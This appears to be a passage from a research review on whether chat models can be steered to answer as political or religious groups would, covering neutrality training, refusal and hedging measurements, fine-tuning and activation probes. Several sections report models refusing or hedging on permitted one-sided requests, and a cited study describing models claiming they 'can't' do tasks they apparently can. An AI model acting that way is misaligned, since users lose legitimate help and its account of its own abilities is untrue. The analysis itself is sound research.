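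Recognition tuning may have restored steerability just by training the model to give the opposing side's answers again. In half of the recognition tasks, the correct answer was the one that the first round of training had taught the model never to give. Researchers could test this explanation by training the model to copy whichever answer the prompt points to, such as the second one listed. That would break the habit of avoiding the opposing side's answers without teaching the model which answer fits which principle. If steerability returned, the earlier failures would look much more like a trained disposition than a missing capability.

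### The same experiment with survey groups

CDEval gives the model a principle to apply. To answer the Pew survey questions, it must recall or infer what a group thinks, which is closer to the ordinary problem of steering. Dierking and colleagues repeated the supervised fine-tuning on these questions, training towards the majority answers of one group at a time.

| Test questions | Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition tuning |
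|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (374) | Steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Politics (374) | Recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Religion (50) | Steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |
| Religion (50) | Recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |

One-sided training reduced steerability again, though by much less than on CDEval, while recognition rose. On politics, recognition rose by 20 points and steerability fell by 15, so a loss of recognition can't explain the loss of steerability here. The low starting score on the recognition test had already suggested that it was a poor measure of what the model knew about these groups. The results on religion went in the same direction, but that test had only 50 questions, so each one moves the score by two points.

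Recognition tuning then raised political steerability to 66%, 20 points higher than before any of this training. The one-sided training can't have hidden that extra ability, because the model hadn't shown it beforehand. The model may already have had information about the two groups that didn't show up in its earlier answers, or it may have learnt something new, since the tuning gave it both groups' majority answers to 345 political questions.

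## Refusal and neutrality training

Dierking and colleagues' one-sided models usually gave the answer that training had favoured when they failed to take the opposing view. A chat model can also fail without taking either side. If a user asks it to argue against gun control as a conservative would, it may decline, fill the argument with caveats, or survey both positions evenly. This looks like a trained disposition because developers openly train for political neutrality, although they describe neutrality mainly as a default and say that users should usually be able to get one side's case if they ask for it.

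### What developers say they train for

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it intends its models to behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company uses it. Many of the Model Spec's rules are defaults. The April version of the *Model Spec* (2025) separates defaults that a user must override explicitly from those that context can override, as when a request to talk like a pirate suspends the guideline against swearing.

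OpenAI's Model Spec has two rules on neutrality: the model should take an objective point of view, and it should present any perspective on request. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists both among the rules that users could override in the February 2025 version. OpenAI quotes the Spec on such requests: "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." Under the two rules together, the model should be neutral by default, but users should be able to steer it toward other views.

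OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes on teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits, along with small edits. The notes mention no change to political neutrality, so both rules probably still apply.

A published rule is only evidence of what a developer intends. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully follow it. When OpenAI later measured compliance across all text-only parts of the Spec, its more recent GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. That overall figure doesn't show how often they followed the rule on one-sided requests. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should publish their specifications and also report how well their models adhere to them.

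Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its model Claude. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (13 November 2025) says the model should not volunteer political opinions and should lean towards balanced information. On request, it should give the best case for most viewpoints, and each side should recognise and support how the model describes its views. This second aim is close to steerability.

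Anthropic also lists examples of character traits it has trained into its models since early 2024 by rewarding answers that fit a written description. Several concern only the model's default answers, such as not offering personal opinions on abortion or gun control. Others might discourage it from writing a one-sided opinion piece, even though the policy allows most such requests. One is not to produce rhetoric that could serve as political advertising or propaganda, and another is to explain different perspectives rather than defend only liberal or only conservative positions. Such an effect on one-sided requests is plausible because Dierking and colleagues found that training on prompts that name no perspective can change the answers to prompts that do. Anthropic doesn't compare a model before and after this training, so its post doesn't establish whether this happened.

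These standards apply to Anthropic's own platforms, where a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation) repeats them. Businesses that use the model through its programming interface can give it other values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A survey researcher who uses the interface without that system prompt therefore tests a different configuration from the one the public uses.

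In October 2025, OpenAI published its own test of political bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press report on the test, judged that the company's adjustments would make the model less likely to play someone with strong political opinions. If so, adjusting the model's default behavior has also made it harder to steer. But this is a reporter's interpretation, not a measured result, and the same report says that a general-purpose model can be prompted to argue for or against almost any position. According to Briefly's copy of the report, the test used about 500 questions drawn from American party platforms and culturally prominent issues, in five political framings. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that OpenAI said GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models. The test measured how models respond to slanted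 questions, so it doesn't show how well they take a side when asked.

### Measured refusals and hedging

Anthropic compared six models using pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from two opposing sides, for example on Democratic and Republican health policies. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, assessments of evidence and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

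- *Even-handedness*: whether the model gives both sides similarly helpful, detailed and well-supported answers.
- *Opposing perspectives*: whether a reply acknowledges the other side, through caveats or counterarguments.
- *Refusals*: whether the model declines to help or answer.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
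| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

(The "under" figures follow from Anthropic's statements about which models ranked highest.)

All six are now older models, but even the highest refusal rate, 9%, is far too low to explain why the model Dierking and colleagues tested failed on half of the Pew political questions it was given. However, Anthropic's figures cover short, single requests, mostly about American politics. A request to speak as a member of a group may produce more refusals than a request for an essay.

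Refusals also can't explain all of Llama 4's low even-handedness score. If its scores are simple shares of pairs and replies, 34% of pairs were uneven, but at most 18% contained a refusal (two replies per pair, each with a 9% refusal rate). At least 16% of all pairs must then have been uneven for another reason, such as a fuller argument for one side.

A high even-handedness score doesn't show that a model is steerable, since a model that answered every request with the same balanced survey might also score high. The hedging figures are also a poor guide to steerability. Opus's 46% is an average over tasks where a counterargument belongs, such as assessing evidence, and tasks where the user may not want one, so we can't infer from it how often Opus hedged when asked for only one side.

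In addition, Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Claude's prompt included instructions to behave with the even-handedness the test measures, and Anthropic says such prompts can noticeably change the results. Ranking the models' post-training would require running all six without system prompts.

The grades are reasonably stable. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same prompts, it agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that the remaining differences arose because Claude put more weight on whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation. For refusals, the models' scores under the two graders correlated at 0.82, a figure also reported in *Political Even-handedness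 Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025). With only six models and mostly low refusal rates, small differences between models deserve little weight.

### Scoring a reply that gives no plain answer

A scorer first has to decide what counts as a refusal. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, sort replies into four kinds. In a *complete refusal*, the model abstains. In a *partial refusal*, it distances itself from the request but still supplies some of what the user asked for. *No refusal* means a direct answer, and *failure* means an irrelevant or meaningless reply. Their refusal rate is

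R = complete / (complete + partial + none).

Suppose a model gives 20 complete refusals, 30 partial ones, 40 direct answers and 10 meaningless replies. Excluding the meaningless replies, its refusal rate is 20/90, or 22%. If the scorer also counts partial refusals, the rate is 50/90, or 56%. Neither figure is a good guide to steerability, because a reply that begins "I do not endorse this" may go on to state the conservative case accurately, and a balanced survey that never takes the requested side would probably count as a direct answer.

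A similar problem arises when a model declines one part of a request. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a separate code for replies that refuse to reveal the model's private reasoning but still give the recommendation the user wanted. A scorer who looks only for phrases such as "I can't" would count these replies as refusals.

Yadav and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the replies. It matched the most common verdict of three AI judges on about 97% of one Llama model's replies, but only 86% of OLMo 7B's. GPT-4o was one of the three judges, so these figures overstate its agreement with the other two. If it sorted about 14% of replies wrongly, its errors could outnumber the refusals of a model that refuses only 5% of the time.

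After counting the refusals, the scorer has to decide what they do to the steerability score. Let *r* be the share of questions the model refuses, *a* its accuracy on the questions it answers, and *b* the accuracy it would have had on the refused questions if it had answered them. Its accuracy without refusals would be

A = (1 − *r*) · *a* + *r* · *b*,

but *b* is unknown. Counting refusals as wrong sets *b* to 0. Dropping them assumes that *b* equals *a*. The table applies both rules, and a third that gives half credit, to two invented models answering two-option questions as conservatives. Model X refuses 40% of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right. Model Y answers every question and gets 65% right.

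| How the scorer treats refusals | Assumed accuracy on refused questions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as wrong | 0% | 48% | 65% |
| Gives half credit, as for a guess | 50% | 68% | 65% |
| Drops them | 80% | 80% | 65% |

Model X scores 17 points below Model Y if refusals count as failures, and 15 points above it if they are excluded. Its true ability could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. To measure how the model behaves for a user, a scorer should count refusals as failures. To estimate what it knows, the scorer should report that range, or at least give the refusal rate alongside the accuracy on answered questions.

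Dropping refusals can also distort group separation. Suppose 70% of conservatives and 30% of liberals oppose a gun law, and a model has learned both figures. It answers normally as a liberal, but as a conservative it refuses in half the cases where it would otherwise oppose the law. Of 100 conservative replies, 35 then oppose the law, 30 support it and 35 are refusals. Once the scorer drops the refusals, opposition among simulated conservatives falls from 70% to 54%. The group separation is then (54 − 30)/40, or about 0.6, instead of the 1 it would be without refusals. This looks like an underestimate of the difference between the groups, but it results entirely from selective refusal.

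### When a refusal may hide a lack of ability

Refusals can have causes other than neutrality or safety training. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) propose a property they call *ideological depth*, which covers both how reliably a model follows political instructions and how many distinct features its internal representation of politics contains. They identify these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

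In the June 2026 revision, Kabir compares the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 126 political prompts covering 12 topics. The models answered with no persona, as a liberal, and as a conservative. For each of these, the prompt included no argument, a liberal argument, or a conservative argument. Kabir recorded refusals and other non-answers as missing, separately from liberal and conservative answers.

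Both models followed the persona more than the argument. Llama refused to answer as a conservative most often on socially contentious topics. When the prompts also contained arguments, Llama's conservative persona gave mostly liberal answers on abortion and climate. Refusal was therefore only part of its failure, and its steerability on these topics would still have been poor with refusals excluded.

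Kabir attributes Gemma's greater steerability to its richer political features, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts.

| Features found by the autoencoders | Gemma | Llama | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on at least one of the 126 prompts | 18,458 | 4,412 | 4.2 |
| Average number active per prompt | – | – | 7.3 |
| More strongly active on one set of political examples than on the opposing set | 334 | 167 | 2.0 |
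| More often active on one set of political examples than on the opposing set | 368 | 157 | 2.3 |

The ratio of 7.3 that Kabir emphasises counts every active feature except those triggered by the marker that opens the text, so a feature for grammar would count as much as one for tax policy. When the count covers only features that distinguish the two sets of political examples, Gemma has about twice as many.

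Some of the remaining difference could come from the autoencoders. Kabir points out that both have 131,000 features and were trained on comparable text from outside chats, which removes some obvious differences between them. But the number of features active at once also depends on how strongly each autoencoder's developers penalised activity, so Gemma's might activate more features on any text. Counting the active features on cooking recipes would help show whether the gap is specific to politics.

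Kabir also gave GPT-4o-mini the written descriptions of the active features and asked the model to name each prompt's topic. The model couldn't assign a topic in 69% of cases for Llama and 39% for Gemma. This suggests that Gemma's features are more informative about politics, although clearer descriptions of Gemma's features would have produced the same difference.

Refusals rose sharply after Kabir switched off 71 of Gemma's political features, which is more direct evidence. The altered model often gave generic safety replies and sometimes failed to follow instructions, which Kabir suggests may be a side effect of removing some other capability. The scoring treats refusals and other non-answers alike, so general damage could explain some of the increase. Switching off 71 equally active features unrelated to politics would test this. If refusals stayed rare, the political features would be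 the more likely cause.

The topics on which Llama refused count against a pure capability explanation. Abortion and other contentious social issues are widely discussed, so an American-oriented training corpus should contain plenty of conservative argument about them. If missing knowledge caused the refusals, one would expect more of them on obscure subjects, whereas safety training encourages models to avoid contentious ones. This evidence isn't decisive, because a model can reproduce many facts about a debate and still be bad at reasoning from one side of it. Some topic results also rest on few prompts. Gun control made up 0.5% of the 1,000 prompts from which Kabir drew the sample, and the design guaranteed only three prompts per topic.

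Testing Llama's base model on the same prompts would help distinguish between the explanations. If the base model succeeded, that would suggest that the refusals come from post-training.

### Sensitive topics and unfamiliar ones

A model that refuses because a topic is sensitive should behave differently from one that refuses because it lacks the information to answer. To see the difference, a tester needs questions that vary both in how sensitive they are and in how much the model has learned about the subject. The examples below assume that the model's training data contains much more about American Catholics than about Mongolians.

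| Request | If refusals follow sensitivity | If refusals follow ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| What American Catholics think about abortion | Frequent | Rare |
| What American Catholics think about saving money | Rare | Rare |
| What Mongolians think about abortion | Frequent | Frequent |
| What Mongolians think about saving money | Rare | Frequent |

Only the first and last rows distinguish between the two explanations. A test with only controversial questions about well-documented groups can show that a model often refuses, but not why, because it has no comparison cases.

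*RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models refuse when the information they are given is inadequate. If a passage gives only a factory's carbon emissions, the model should decline to say whether the factory is ethical. If a passage says that 80% of users have adopted a feature, the model should agree that the feature is common. A similar test for group views would ask what a group believes, with and without a passage reporting its members' survey answers. A model that declined only without the passage would be responding to missing information, while one that declined both times would be reacting to something else, such as the topic or the task. The question would have to be about the group's view, because whether most Catholics consider a factory ethical is a fact, but whether it is ethical is a value judgement.

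Whether a model refuses a political question can also depend on which country the question concerns. In an example from Yadav and colleagues, the Chinese-developed model Qwen 2.5 32B refused to answer a question about a topic sensitive in China but answered one about a topic sensitive in France. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because a Chinese developer's model was probably trained on at least as much text about China as about France.

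Yadav and colleagues assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half based on censored tweets and half adapted from prompts likely to trigger censorship in China. They reduced each prompt to its topics and asked seven models whether they could answer questions about those topics. They counted a refusal at this stage as censorship and concluded that most of the models censor to some degree. But a model that knows little about a topic may correctly answer "no", and their definition of complete refusal includes replies such as "I don't know". Scoring professed ignorance separately from unwillingness would make the result easier to interpret.

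The wording of a refusal is weak evidence of its cause. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) examines long conversations in which a model sometimes responded that it couldn't do something. The paper compares these refusals with the model's normal performance and infers that the model was selectively following a policy rather than lacking the information. Because this is a qualitative interpretation, it doesn't show how often the stated reason for a refusal is wrong, but it does suggest that testers shouldn't accept "I can't" as proof of missing capability.

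Refusal can also be identified from internal features in some chat models. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these features are distinct from those representing harm.

A recognition test is often a simpler way to learn what a refusing model knows. The tester should use the same questions that the model refused, since its knowledge of other topics may be better or worse. If the model does much better than chance for each group, missing knowledge is an unlikely cause of those refusals. If it refuses the recognition test too, the tester still has no measure of its knowledge and shouldn't record the result as ignorance.

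## Small fine-tunes: recovery or new learning

Researchers can test whether a chat model has an ability it doesn't use by training it a little more and seeing whether the ability appears. If it appears quickly, that suggests the model already had it. Success after a lot of training is weak evidence of this, and most published fine-tunes are larger than they first look. The best-known ones also start from base models, so they can't show that a chat model has kept any of its base model's abilities.

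### The claim that alignment is superficial

Much of the inference's appeal comes from a claim in the 2023 paper *LIMA*. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and human judges often rated the result as highly as assistants with much heavier training. They proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

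Later work partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) found that base models and their aligned versions usually choose the same next word, and that many of the differences concern style. Lake and colleagues' success in getting a base model to imitate its chat version also supports the hypothesis. But *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that performance on tasks such as mathematics keeps rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning teaches only style.

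Even if the hypothesis about what post-training adds to a base model is correct, we can only find out what post-training left intact by fine-tuning the chat model itself.

### What counts as little training

Three studies that trained models on human answers give a sense of the usual scale of such training. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict how American demographic groups answer surveys. Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues developed alongside their comparison of base and chat models, uses a much wider mix of tasks. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trained a small chat model to match the answers of the public as a whole.

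| Study | Main starting point | Training examples | Updates | Share of weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Base models | About 71,000 pairs of a question and a group | About 280 per pass | 0.06% |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Base models | 38,800 sequences, most with several answers | About 19 | All |
| Jo | Chat model | About 1,050 questions | About 66 per pass, up to 50 passes | – |

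(The numbers of updates follow from the sizes of the datasets and batches. The 0.06% is for Llama-2-7B.)

Spectrum Tuning makes very few updates to the model, but each one averages over 2,048 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model learns from up to 40 million tokens in total. Training took 16 to 30 hours on four data-centre GPUs, depending on the model.

Training only a small share of a model's weights can still leave room for new learning. Suh and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to some of them. In place of a weight matrix *W*, the model computes with *W* + *sBA*, where *B* and *A* are thin trainable matrices and *s* is a fixed scale. The researchers set the thin side to 8 and corrected two matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, which gives about 4.2 million trainable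 numbers. That is a very small part of the model but about 60 numbers for every training example, so the correction had plenty of room to store information from those examples.

A few examples may be enough to teach a model to pass a test if a simple rule can pass it. On Dierking and colleagues' political questions, the two groups' majorities always disagreed, and the model's default answer matched the liberal majority 82% of the time. If the model learnt only to keep its default for liberals and reverse it for conservatives, it would be right for both groups on 82% of the questions, more than the 66% it reached after recognition tuning. A few dozen examples could teach that rule, which requires no knowledge of what conservatives think. Adding questions on which the groups agree would expose the rule, because reversing the default would usually give the wrong answer on them.

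### SubPOP: training on survey distributions

Suh and colleagues' dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from the American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups to each. The model reads the group's name and the question, and training moves the probabilities of its answer letters towards the group's real answers. The loss is

L = E_{q,g} [ Σ_a p_H(*a* | *q*, *g*) · log( p_H(*a* | *q*, *g*) / p_θ(*a* | *q*, *g*) ) ],

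where p_H is the share of group *g* that chose answer *a* to question *q*, and p_θ is the model's probability for that answer. This is the KL divergence between the two distributions, averaged over questions and groups. It grows quickly when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose.

They tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions from panel surveys they had left out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' answers, so lower is better. "Before" is the best result from four prompts.

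| Base model | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

An even split over the options gives a distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. Resampling the human respondents gives 0.031 and 0.033, which is about as well as any model could do. Suh and colleagues report that training cut the distance on OpinionQA by 32–46%, but the averages in the table show a cut of 32–40%.

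Much of this gain depends on learning how answers are distributed within each group. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on only each group's most common answer, the distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, hardly better than the 0.173 from prompting. The model had still been trained on the answer each group favoured, so this distance is a poor measure of whether a model knows what a group's majority thinks.

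The gains carried over to new topics, though unevenly. For the three smaller models, the distance fell by 24–30% on a survey about guns, a topic that none of the training surveys focused on, and by 54–67% on a survey about trust in science, which is close to training surveys about scientists and the pandemic. One would expect this if the models had learnt a good deal from related questions. But relatedness doesn't fully explain the results, because the privacy survey also had a closely related training survey and improved by only 8–9% for two of the three models.

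Transfer to new groups is better evidence that the models already had some of the knowledge. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and measured how much of the gap between prompting and the human limit it closed. On average, it closed 47% of the gap for the 22 groups in the training data and 43% for groups outside it. Some of the new groups are very similar to training groups, as "very conservative" is to "conservative". The age groups are more informative because no training group was defined by age, and the model still closed about 45% of the gap for them.

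A model could also close much of that gap by learning how Americans in general answer surveys. To test this, Suh and colleagues named one group in the prompt and compared the model's predictions with another group's real answers. If the model uses the group's name, its predictions for 18-to-29-year-olds should fit people over 65 worse than they fit people in their thirties. The fine-tuned model showed this pattern for age, and the base model didn't. Since fine-tuning never linked an age group to an opinion, the model most likely learnt those links in pretraining and learnt to use them in fine-tuning.

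This looks like recovery, but post-training hadn't suppressed the ability, because the model was a base model. Before the fine-tune, naming a group didn't steer it, so its failure looks more like a read-out failure that dates from pretraining. If its chat version fails in the same way, we can't assume that post-training caused it.

### Spectrum Tuning

Spectrum Tuning trains a model to predict a series of answers that all come from the same source, such as one person or one random process. Each training sequence begins with a description *z*, followed by inputs *x* and answers *y* in random order. The loss counts only the answers:

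L = − Σ_k log p(*y_k* | *z*, *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x_{k−1}*, *y_{k−1}*, *x_k*).

The model predicts the first answer from only the description and the question, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible answers. It does best on later answers by using the earlier ones to narrow the range. A fifth of the sequences omit the description and exclude the first answer from the loss. The model trains on each sequence only once, which makes answers harder to memorise.

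The training data are part of Spectrum Suite and include people's answers to Pew surveys and votes on political statements from online consultations. All the test tasks come from other sources. On these, Sorensen and colleagues' tuned models mostly matched the base models and sometimes beat them. On multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons, but their accuracy was higher in only three, lower in two and about the same in ten. On tasks that required matching whole distributions of answers, they did better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one.

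The advantage over ordinary chat models was larger. The tuned models correctly predicted one person's answers to the World Values Survey 42–44% of the time, 2 to 4 percentage points more often than the chat models. On country-specific questions from GlobalOpinionQA, their error was 0.077 to 0.091, compared with 0.163 to 0.274 for the chat models.

However, these models never went through ordinary post-training, so they had no trained disposition to lose. They show that developers can train a model to follow instructions of this kind without making it less steerable, but they are poor assistants. The tuned Gemma scored 6 on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of chat answers, while Google's own chat version scored 54.

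### Fine-tunes that start from a chat model

In one experiment that bears directly on recovery, Sorensen and colleagues applied the same training to the chat models. The table averages the results over the three model families. Multiple-choice loss and accuracy are relative to the standard run from base weights, and the last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distributions.

| Starting model | Further training | Multiple-choice loss | Multiple-choice accuracy | Error on distributions |
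|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | None | 2.62 | 0.98 | 0.228 |
| Chat | Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.069 |
| Base | None | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.083 |
| Base | Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.069 |

After about 19 updates, the chat models matched distributions as well as models that had never been through ordinary post-training. The test tasks came from new sources, so the chat models can't simply have memorised the answers. This is good evidence that post-training hadn't erased whatever these tasks require.

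As in the comparison of base and chat models, though, the tasks mostly don't require knowledge of groups. The tests of distributions include survey questions, but for the runs that began from chat weights, Sorensen and colleagues report only the average over all the tests, which doesn't show the survey results separately. Accuracy rose by only about 4% in relative terms, while loss fell by more than half, so the training mainly corrected overconfidence. It would count as recovering steerability towards groups only if group separation improved too.

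Suh and colleagues also repeated their fine-tune on a chat model, Llama-2-7B-chat. Its distance on OpinionQA fell from 0.308 to 0.109, almost level with the fine-tuned base model's 0.106. About two-thirds of that improvement needed no knowledge of the question or the group. Before fine-tuning, the chat model did much worse than an even split because it put most of its probability on one letter, such as A. Learning to spread its answers evenly would have been enough to bring its distance down to 0.178. The remaining improvement of 0.069 is about what the base model gained from the same training. Suh and colleagues tested only the base model to see whether its predictions followed the group's name, so the chat model may or may not have become more steerable.

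Jo's results show the same problem in a simpler setting. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct began with an average distance of 0.22 on OpinionQA, and training reduced this to 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen. But flattening the original model's probabilities, using one number for all questions, reduced it to 0.17. So more than half of the gain didn't require teaching the model anything about any question. The prompts named no group, so the experiment measures how well the model represents the public, not how well it can be steered.

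Small political fine-tunes of chat models also exist, but they usually train the model towards one group at a time. OpinionGPT, the set of Reddit-trained versions of Phi-3-mini that Williams and colleagues compared with persona prompts, uses a separate LoRA adapter for each group. The tester selects a group by switching adapters, and the prompt names no group. The training posts also supply the group's opinions directly, so a good score from the conservative adapter shows that the model can learn from conservative posts but is little evidence of what it knew before. Williams and colleagues mention other projects that train on news articles or party manifestos to move a model to the left or right. These change the model's default view, so the same objection applies.

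Suh and colleagues describe group preference optimisation as training a model across many groups so that it can predict a new group's opinions from a few of that group's answers. This is a sensible way to build a predictor, but the answers in the prompt carry information about the new group, so a test of recovery would have to give only the group's name.

### Telling recovery from teaching

The most obvious check is to plot performance against the amount of training. If the model already had the ability, its score should jump after a few examples and then level off, perhaps near the score of its base model. If it is learning the group's views from the data, its score should keep rising as the data cover more topics. SubPOP's curve shows signs of both. A quarter of the data gave 72–78% of the full improvement, but the distance was still falling at the end. Suh and colleagues estimate that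 Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to get from 0.096 to 0.07, a reduction of roughly 7% each time the data doubles.

A quarter of SubPOP is still about 18,000 examples, far too many to count as a small fine-tune. Suh and colleagues have no measurements between zero and perhaps a thousand examples, the range that would help to identify recovery. An early jump in performance would need a further check, because a model can learn to stop answering "A" just as quickly.

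Training on format alone provides that check. Sorensen and colleagues tried something close to it from base weights. They trained on 3,900 sequences from ordinary capability tests, laid out like their own data, and compared the result with training on 3,900 sequences from the Spectrum training set. Multiple-choice loss fell equally with both, from 1.19 to 1.03 on the scale used above, so the format, or general practice at answering from examples, explains most of the improvement on that measure. Content did matter for matching distributions, where the error was 0.111 after training on capability data and 0.086 after training on Spectrum data. Running the same comparison from chat weights would show how much of the chat models' apparent recovery also came from format.

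One could train the chat model on the whole public's survey answers without ever mentioning a group. This would teach it the layout and the usual spread of answers. If the model's answers then differed suitably when the prompt named Catholics or atheists, the knowledge behind that difference must have been there before the fine-tuning. Jo's fine-tune was of this kind, and adding group names to the test questions would have completed the experiment.

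Testing on held-out topics does not fully settle whether a fine-tune recovered an ability or taught a new one. Jo trained separate models on eight topics, such as religion, politics and COVID-19, and found that training on almost any topic improved the match on almost all the others. Jo suggests that the topics are related, which fits the especially large gains on trust in institutions after training on politics. But a model that had only learnt to spread out its answers would also improve on every topic. Measuring group separation on the held-out topics avoids this problem, because a general change in spread can't make the groups differ in the right direction.

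Held-out groups are a stronger test, provided they differ in kind from the training groups. A researcher could train on income groups and test on religious ones, as Suh and colleagues in effect did with age. A researcher could also replace group names with arbitrary codes in both training and testing, such as "group K" for "Republicans", so that the model can use only what the training data contain about each group. If real names work no better than codes, the model probably learned everything it used from the fine-tune. If they work much better, especially after few examples, the model was drawing on what it already associated with those names.

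Another useful control would be to run the same fine-tune on a model known to lack the knowledge, such as one whose pretraining text contained almost nothing about the group. Any improvement in that model must come from the training itself, so only a larger improvement in the chat model counts as evidence of recovery. None of these studies included such a model. Experiments in which researchers hide an ability in a model provide the opposite control, since they show how much training it takes to bring back an ability the model certainly has.

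Comparing how quickly the base and chat models learn from the same fine-tune can show whether post-training erased anything. If the chat model needs much more data to reach the same score, it has probably lost some of what the base model still has. Existing results suggest that post-training erased little, if anything. Spectrum Tuning ended with 8% higher loss on multiple-choice questions and 5% higher loss on free text when it started from chat weights rather than base weights, though its accuracy was slightly higher. After SubPOP training, Llama-2-7B-chat was nearly level with the base model on OpinionQA but clearly behind on the General Social Survey (0.148 against 0.121). That gap could reflect lost knowledge, but the chat model also started much further behind (0.383 against 0.206) and may only have needed longer training.

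## Reading group opinions from a model's internal activations

Fine-tuning changes the model, so it is hard to tell afterwards how much information about a group's opinions the model already contained. A probe predicts the group's real answers from the model's activations without changing the model. If the probe's predictions are closer to those answers than the model's own responses are, the activations may contain information that is missing from the responses. But researchers have to train the probe, so they still need to check how much of its accuracy comes from that training.

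### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer adds to a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which has 4,096 entries in many models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. To build a probe for group opinions, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Write prompts that each name a group and ask a survey question. Santurkar and colleagues' three ways of naming a group would all do.
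2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream *x* at one layer, usually at the last token, just before the model answers.
3. Fit a softmax regression that turns *x* into a predicted share for each answer option.
4. Test it on questions left out of the fitting.

The predicted share for option *k* is

π̂(*k*) = exp(θ_k · *x*) / Σ_j exp(θ_j · *x*),

where θ_k is a list of weights as long as *x*. Fitting adjusts the weights to bring the predicted shares close to the group's real shares π. The score is the KL divergence between the two, the same measure that Suh and colleagues used to train on survey answers, so lower is better. Suppose *x* had only two entries, 1.0 and 0.5, and the weights were 0.8 and 0.2 for "yes" and zero for "no". "Yes" would score 0.9 and "no" would score 0, so the probe would predict 71% "yes". If 65% of the group really said yes, the divergence would be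 about 0.009.

A real probe that reads 4,096 activation entries and scores three options has 12,288 weights, which are the same for every question. It can therefore work on new questions only if the activations encode the popular option in a similar way across questions.

### A gap between activations and answers

In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang applied this method to 22 demographic groups. Their probes came 52–66% closer to the human answer distributions than the models' next-token outputs did. A machine-written online summary of the paper breaks the improvement down by model, but its details need some caution because they are second-hand and it gives the number of questions as 321 in one place and 1,282 in another.

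| Model | Reduction in KL, two-option questions | Reduction in KL, three-option questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 50% |
| Vicuna-7B | 82% | 71% |

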